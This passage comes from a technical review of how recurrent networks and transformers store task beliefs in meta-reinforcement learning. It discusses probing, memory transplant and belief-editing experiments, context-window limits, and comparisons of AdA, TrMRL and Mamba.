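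Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* that the LSTM controlling a two-legged robot encodes important physical parameters. They randomised 61 of these parameters during training, including joint masses and the pelvis's centre of mass. Across ten simulated sets of physics, LSTMs trained this way stayed upright for the full 40 seconds every time, while networks without memory averaged 22.1 seconds. LSTMs trained with fixed physics averaged only 23.5 seconds, so memory helped little unless the physics had varied during training.

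### Transplanting part of a memory

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed selected parts of agents' memories. This can show which parts mattered, unlike erasing an entire memory. The team trained RL²-style agents in several video games and in random 10 × 10 mazes, where the agent sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it. The networks included GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design.

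After an agent had solved a maze, it took the same route in every episode, and its memory settled into a closed loop that repeated with the route. When Li and colleagues disturbed the memory or the agent's position, the memory soon returned to the loop. Because the memory keeps changing while the task stays the same, a single snapshot mixes information about the maze with the agent's progress through it. Li and colleagues therefore represented each loop by its centre.

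They compared the loop centres with the agents' routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two datasets that correlate most strongly. In trained agents, the correlations stayed above 0.7 across ten directions. In a random network constrained to produce the same actions, they dropped sharply after three. Similar routes therefore had similar loops, mostly because of training.

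Li and colleagues then took the memory state of an agent that already knew a good route and transplanted only the directions most correlated with routes, randomising the rest. The agent followed the route without exploring first, typically settling on it in about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised those directions and preserved the rest, the advantage disappeared. The directions were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the benefit, which is a stronger result than any of the decoding scores. However, Li and colleagues had chosen them for their correlation with routes, and two mazes with different walls can have the same best route. They may therefore have transplanted a plan for the maze rather than a description of it.

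## How does attention-based context differ from recurrent memory as a place for task beliefs?

An experimenter can change how a recurrent agent behaves in a maze by transplanting part of its memory, because the agent has no other record of the past. A transformer's context still holds the earlier steps, or vectors computed from them, so the transformer can work out the task again each time it acts. A task belief may therefore be harder to find and to change in a transformer.

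### Compressing the past or keeping it

A recurrent network has to choose what to keep from each step as the step arrives, before it knows which decisions are coming. If C_t is everything the agent has experienced up to step t, w is the task and h_t is the memory, then

I(w; h_t) ≤ I(w; C_t),

and every later action can depend on C_t only through h_t. Whatever the network leaves out at step t is lost unless the agent comes across it again.

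Attention lets a network postpone selecting which past information to use. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden binary variables, c and f. The reward depends only on c, and the observation is 0 if the variables are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose the history so far reveals f but gives no information about c. At this point f is useless, since both values of c are equally likely whatever f is. But if the next observation is 0, then c equals f, and a recurrent model that had discarded f could not infer c. A transformer can leave the evidence about f in its context and retrieve it when the observation arrives.

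An optimal recurrent model must therefore have f in its memory before the observation, but an optimal transformer need not have f at its newest token. A probe can fail to find f at that token even when the transformer is about to respond correctly.

Transformers also have much more storage than recurrent networks, so they have little need to compress. Li and colleagues compare GRUs that have two layers of 128 units with four-layer transformers of width 128 that read sequences of 64 tokens. The GRUs carry 256 numbers from step to step, while the transformers can attend to vectors containing 4 × 64 × 128 = 32,768 numbers by the end of a sequence. AdA's main single-agent version saves 300 vectors of 1,536 numbers in each of six layers, or about 2.8 million numbers.

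### What this changes for a probe

While a recurrent agent's task belief can only be in its memory vector, a transformer's could be at the newest token, at the context tokens (as in Fang and Rajan's DPTs), or spread over several layers. The transformer may not compute parts of the belief until they are needed to answer a query.

Probing everything the transformer can attend to would avoid the search, but it would reveal little about whether the transformer itself had inferred the task. The inputs to the first layer are linear maps of the raw steps, so the probe would effectively receive the raw context. With enough capacity and data, it could infer the task by itself, even from an untrained network. A probe on a single token is more informative, but even untrained attention can put a useful average of the context there, such as the fraction of heads in a series of coin flips.

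The raw-context baseline therefore matters more for a transformer than for a recurrent agent. For a recurrent agent, it mainly measures how much the memory could have retained, and the latest observation and an untrained network are more relevant baselines.

### When old evidence drops out

Most transformers can attend to only a limited number of steps. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) replaces the recurrent network in RL² with a transformer, named TrMRL. At every step, TrMRL recomputes its activations from the N most recent transitions. When a new transition arrives, the oldest one drops out, and nothing computed from it remains. Adding layers does not let TrMRL use older transitions.

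Suppose an agent walks at random through a Dark Room with 100 squares, reaches the goal at step 10 and does not return. If a transformer's context window holds the last N = 50 transitions, a decoder could identify the goal with certainty up to step 59. At step 60 the reward leaves the window. If the remaining transitions show 30 different empty squares, the goal could be on any of the other 70, and the highest possible decoding accuracy falls from 100% to 1.4%. The experimenter therefore has to calculate this ceiling from the window for this kind of transformer, but from the whole history for a recurrent agent.

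The agent's behaviour can hide this limit, because a trained agent that keeps returning to the goal adds a new reward to its context each time and never has to remember the location for long. To test its memory, the experimenter would have to keep it away from the goal for more than N steps.

Recurrent memory usually fades more gradually. If a network multiplies its old memory by 0.99 at each step, evidence from 200 steps ago has 13% of its original weight. With a factor of 0.999, it has 82%. A plot of probe accuracy against the time since the evidence appeared should therefore slope downward for such a network, but drop abruptly at N steps for TrMRL.

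AdA falls between these cases because its saved activations can carry information from earlier steps that are no longer saved themselves. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind tested versions that saved 100 to 700 vectors in each of the six layers.

| Saved vectors per layer | Furthest reach, in steps | Layers needed to reach back 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | Out of reach |
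| 300 | 1,800 | 5 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 700 | 4,200 | 3 |

The last column suggests why AdA's scores after five trials kept improving with more saved vectors, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps and 300 vectors already gave a reach of 1,800. With 300 vectors, evidence from the beginning has to pass through five of the six layers to reach the end of the fifth trial. That leaves little room for further computation, although the tokens along the way can also process the evidence. With 700 vectors, three layers are enough.

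Training may also do little to support this relay. AdA's training algorithm processes 80 steps at a time, and in the original Transformer-XL design the learning signal does not flow back into saved vectors. If AdA follows that design, the agent gets no direct training in storing information it will need several hundred steps later.

DeepMind also built a version that combines both kinds of memory. A GRU reads every step, and the transformer saves only one GRU output in four, which extends its reach from 1,800 steps to 7,200. Evidence that appears between two saved steps reaches the transformer only if the GRU carries it to the next saved step. The longer memory improved adaptation when the agent had trained on up to 24 trials per task, but not when it had trained on at most six, apparently because an agent trained on so few trials never had to use old evidence.

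### Is the output of attention a task representation?

Melo argues that attention produces a task representation as a matter of course. TrMRL encodes each transition, with its state, action and reward, as a vector φ_t. Melo proposes representing the task as a weighted sum of these vectors,

μ = Σₜ αₜ W φₜ, with Σₜ αₜ = 1,

where W is a linear map. An attention head computes a sum of exactly this form, with weights that depend on the current step. Hoppmann and Scholz take the argument further in their survey and write that every attention layer minimises uncertainty about the task.

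A weighted sum can certainly carry a belief. If ℓₜ(w) is the log probability that task w gives to step t, then

log b(w) = log p(w) + Σₜ ℓₜ(w) − log Z.

If an attention head's value vector at each step t contains ℓₜ(w) for every task w, and the head attends equally to all n steps, it outputs the average of ℓₜ(w) over those steps. Multiplying this average by n and adding the log prior gives the log belief, up to a constant.

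The factor n matters because attention averages the evidence instead of adding it up. Two wins in three pulls and 20 wins in 30 have the same average. Yet if the arm's win probability was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before any pulls, the probability that it is above one half is 69% after the three pulls and 96% after the 30. A recurrent network can keep a running total, but a transformer has to get n from another source, such as a positional encoding or a constant first token whose share of the attention shrinks as the context grows.

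Melo's theorem does not establish that trained networks compute such a belief. It concerns vectors eₜ of length 1 and shows that attention finds their "consensus", the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to them. For any other vector u of length 1, the weighted average similarity is

Σₜ αₜ (eₜ · u) = (Σₜ αₜ eₜ) · u,

which is largest when u points in the same direction as the weighted sum. This holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. The proof treats the attention weights as an approximation to a posterior distribution over the vectors, but nothing in it connects that distribution to the task. The theorem shows that the output is a good average of whatever the head attends to, which is a much weaker claim than Hoppmann and Scholz's.

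The experiments leave the same gap. Melo ran a trained policy on 30 versions of a task in which a simulated cheetah must run at an unknown target speed. Activations in later layers were more similar to those of the last layer, and a linear regression on them predicted the policy's actions on ten held-out tasks more accurately. But successive layers of a trained network tend to approach the last layer whatever it encodes, and predicting the action does not require the target speed. The encoded transitions did separate by target speed, with those for a speed of 1.0 lying between those for 0.5 and 1.5. But the encoded transitions are the inputs to the first attention layer, so attention cannot have produced the separation. A regression that predicted the target speed from each layer's attention output would have been a more direct test.

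### Compact codes in sequence predictors

Transformers that predict sequences provide better evidence about whether attention leads to a compact belief. Unlike policies, they take no actions and do not affect what they see next, but researchers can often calculate the exact belief for every context.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. In these models, a hidden state changes at random and each transition emits a token, so a good predictor should track the probability of every hidden state. A fixed but unknown task is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

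One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about those states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression, the researchers found the same fractal in the 64-dimensional residual stream at the last layer. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the fractal collapsed to a point.

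In their other main process, two random bits precede a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. A predictor can have 36 distinct beliefs about this process, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues found the full belief geometry in the concatenated activations of all layers, but not in the last layer alone. Distances between the concatenated representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token, and a probe of only the last layer would have missed some of them.

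Balcells and colleagues found similar representations in six open language models, which had not been trained on the processes. They gave the models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. The best linear probe for each combination reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief better than the exact next-token probabilities did, so the probes were not just recovering the models' next-token predictions.

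Two details limit what this shows about task beliefs. First, Balcells and colleagues fitted their probes to the last 5,000 tokens of each sequence, after the models' predictions had settled. The probes therefore decoded the hidden state of a process the model had probably already identified, whereas a task probe would try to decode which process it was. Second, the baselines were high. In three of four representative processes, probes scored surprisingly well on activations from sequences that preserved at most each token's dependence on the previous one. Large networks make much of the recent context linearly decodable, whether or not they track a belief.

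*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* comes closer to task identity. Its two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from K different Markov chains, each with ten states. When K was small, the first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, and the second attention layer averaged these vectors,

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

This is a sum like Melo's, with nearly equal weights. Here, though, the researchers tested whether the network used it to identify the chain. They took the average vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network read a sequence from chain A. The network then made predictions that fitted chain B. During training, the vector's information about the chain's identity rose toward the maximum of log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for 64 chains.

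The same architecture can also work without a compact code. When K was above about 94, the networks first learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what had followed them. They looked up only what the current prediction needed, so no single vector had to identify the chain. With more training, networks with K somewhat above 94 switched to the compact code. The researchers estimate that the switch would never happen with more than about 7,000 chains, although they got this figure by extrapolating how long the switch takes.

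These thresholds come from one architecture and one family of tasks, so they don't imply that a DPT trained on 80 goals must have a compact goal code. But they show that the number of training tasks and the length of training can determine whether a task probe succeeds. A network might predict well at two points in training but contain a decodable task vector only at the later one.

Even where a task vector exists, it may hold only part of the task information the network uses. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples. They extracted a vector from the activations after the examples and inserted it into a prompt without examples. In a three-layer network, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but the error was lower with the actual examples. Task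 vectors were generally less distinct in deeper networks and tended to disperse as the context grew. The researchers found no sign of a task vector when each example had an extra token between its input and output.

Adding a loss that trained the network to answer from the vector alone produced a much stronger vector. The network then performed about as well with only this vector as with many examples. The extra loss gives a transformer something like the bottleneck that a recurrent network has by design. Without it, training did little to make the network store everything about the task in one place.

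### Changing a belief when the evidence is still there

If a transformer can recompute its belief from the context, editing the belief may have no lasting effect. Balcells and colleagues observed this when they moved the decoded belief to a target value at one layer and used probes to check what the later layers encoded. After edits in roughly the first third of the network, later layers often removed the change and restored predictions based on the real context. Edits made beyond the first third usually persisted, except in the two Gemma models. Editing only the last ten tokens could also shift the models' output toward the inserted belief, and worked best in the final third of the layers.

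Li and colleagues ran into the same problem when they exchanged beliefs between pairs of sequences. In the transformer, the unchanged layers and positions undid a change to any single layer or position, so they changed the relevant part of the residual stream at every layer and every position up to the chosen one. Two tokens later, the exchange still had only 37% to 77% of the effect that exact Bayesian updating would give, partly because the network rebuilt some of the original belief from the tokens. In the GRU, exchanging the corresponding part of the memory and letting the network continue had 99% to 104% of the Bayesian effect. The two ranges may cover different components of the belief, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much of the original belief the transformer rebuilt.

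A failed edit is thus weaker evidence against a task belief in a transformer than in a recurrent agent. In Dark Room, changing the decoded goal at the newest token might not alter the agent's path, because a later layer has read the rewarded step again. Blocking attention to that step at the same time would help rule this out.

### Which kind of memory adapts better?

DeepMind compared three memories for AdA: a plain GRU, a GRU with attention over its own past states, and a Transformer-XL. Each agent had 76 million parameters in total and trained for 50 billion steps on the same pool of tasks. The Transformer-XL adapted best. Adding attention to the GRU made up most of the difference, even though this agent stored only 64 past states. It stored one state every eight steps, so its memory covered 512 steps, less than two of the longest trials.

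DeepMind concludes that recurrent networks without attention cannot adapt in XLand 2.0. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a single training run of one recurrent design, although it reports little variation between runs of AdA. Recurrent agents adapt in the simpler XLand-MiniGrid.

The result for the GRU with attention suggests that the plain GRU may encode useful information but fail to keep it. Attention can retrieve only what the GRU's state contained at an earlier step, so if the retrieved states helped, the GRU must have encoded something useful at the time. However, attention also changes how the GRU trains, so the plain GRU may not store the same information. One could test this by training a probe to decode a hidden rule from the plain GRU's state just after the agent discovers the rule and again at the start of the next trial.

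Attention has a less consistent advantage in Melo's comparisons. TrMRL generally learned as well as RL² or better in locomotion and robot manipulation, with three training runs per method. It also performed best at target speeds above the training range. VariBAD trains a recurrent network to infer a distribution over tasks by predicting rewards and transitions. It did better when the same transitions were compatible with many tasks, especially when a robot had to push an object to an unknown location. Representing uncertainty about the task matters most in these cases, but VariBAD differs from TrMRL in its training objective as well as its memory. On a larger set of 45 manipulation tasks, TrMRL did best and VariBAD did worse than plain RL².

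For algorithm distillation, recurrent memory came out ahead. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, compared a transformer with Mamba, whose memory follows an update of the form

hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B xₖ.

Mamba can adjust how it updates its memory based on the current input, so it can retain some steps longer than others. The two networks had similar numbers of parameters, between 6 and 14 million, and trained on the same learning histories. Mamba earned higher returns in all four environments across three training runs and ten unseen tasks per environment. Its lead was small when a robot arm had to reach a hidden target and when a simulated cheetah had to run at a hidden speed, but larger when a four-legged robot had to run in a hidden direction and when an arm had to push an object to an unknown place.

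Beaussant and Mounsif attribute the difference to Mamba's ability to model long sequences. They also found Mamba more stable and easier to tune, which could explain some of its lead. The cheetah task needed a context covering a whole learning history, with some episodes left out, while the reaching task worked best with a shorter one.

The AdA and Mamba results don't necessarily conflict. A target speed or direction is one number that an agent can estimate by averaging over many steps, and a recurrent update does this well. In XLand, an agent may need to recall which two objects it brought together several hundred steps earlier, and attention is well suited to retrieving a single event. But the studies also differ in their training methods, recurrent designs and network sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

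### Which kind of memory retains more?

None of those three comparisons includes a probe for the task. Li and colleagues measured what GRUs and transformers retain, but in a simpler setting. They trained both to predict tokens from small hidden Markov worlds until their predictions were almost optimal, then trained them to choose an action whenever a query token appeared. The reward depended on one hidden variable (the task variable) but not on another (the nuisance variable).

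The GRU retained less of the information that the new objective did not need than the transformer did, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. Their prediction had seemed reasonable because a recurrent network has to carry its belief forward. They looked at the part of the nuisance belief that affects later tokens but not the next one, and measured how decodable it remained relative to the original network. At the query token, the GRU scored 0.19 to 0.75 lower than the transformer in the training conditions where nothing protected this information. In a world where the nuisance variable changed slowly, the GRU retained 0.14 to 0.53 at ordinary tokens and the transformer 0.79 to 0.95.

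This is likely because a GRU uses the same state to remember and to make decisions. When training changes the state to improve decisions, it also changes what the network remembers at all other steps. A transformer can change its computation at the query token while leaving the representations of the context tokens largely unchanged.

The shared state becomes an advantage when the training objective requires the information. Some networks were trained with a penalty for moving away from their original predictions, which depended on the nuisance variable. With this penalty, the GRU kept all of the measured component and the transformer kept 0.64 of it under strong and prolonged weight decay, which shrinks any weights that training does not maintain. In worlds where the agent needed the nuisance variable to interpret later evidence about the task, as with c and f, the GRU kept using it under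 every objective.

This would imply that a recurrent in-context policy should retain what later decisions require, but may lose other task details more thoroughly than a transformer does. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its decisions last one step and the actions don't affect later observations, so the networks never had to explore.

It also shows that a recurrent memory may hold information that has little effect on the network's predictions. After supervised training on the correct actions, more than half of the measured component could still be decoded from the GRU's state, but its effect on later predictions had dropped to about 1% of the original.

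### Adaptation and decodability are separate questions

Two networks can earn nearly the same reward and still differ in what they encode or use. Among Li and colleagues' transformers, one trained by reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for change earned an average reward of 0.691, and one trained on correct actions earned 0.693. Swapping the nuisance belief affected the first network's decisions as much as before, but the second's only 15% as much. The part of the belief that doesn't affect the next token was as decodable as before in the first network and 75% as decodable in the second.

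AdA's advantage over a GRU may come from its ability to look up past events when needed, in which case less of the task might be decodable from its newest token. The advantage is therefore not evidence that AdA's task beliefs are easier to decode. Similarly, Mamba's higher returns do not show that its memory contains a cleaner belief than the transformer's activations do. A recurrent agent can also hold a belief about the task and fail to act on it, as Kuo and colleagues' standard agent probably did in the oracle bandit.

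A fair comparison would train a recurrent agent and a transformer on the same tasks until they earned similar returns, then probe vectors of the same size that feed the policy. An experimenter could use XLand-MiniGrid to test the structural difference directly, by training both agents on episodes in which a hidden rule discovered in the first trial is useless in the second, because the goal has changed, and useful again in the third. During the second trial, a recurrent agent that will succeed in the third must have the rule in its memory. The transformer can attend back to the first trial, so the vector at its newest token might not encode the rule until the third trial begins.
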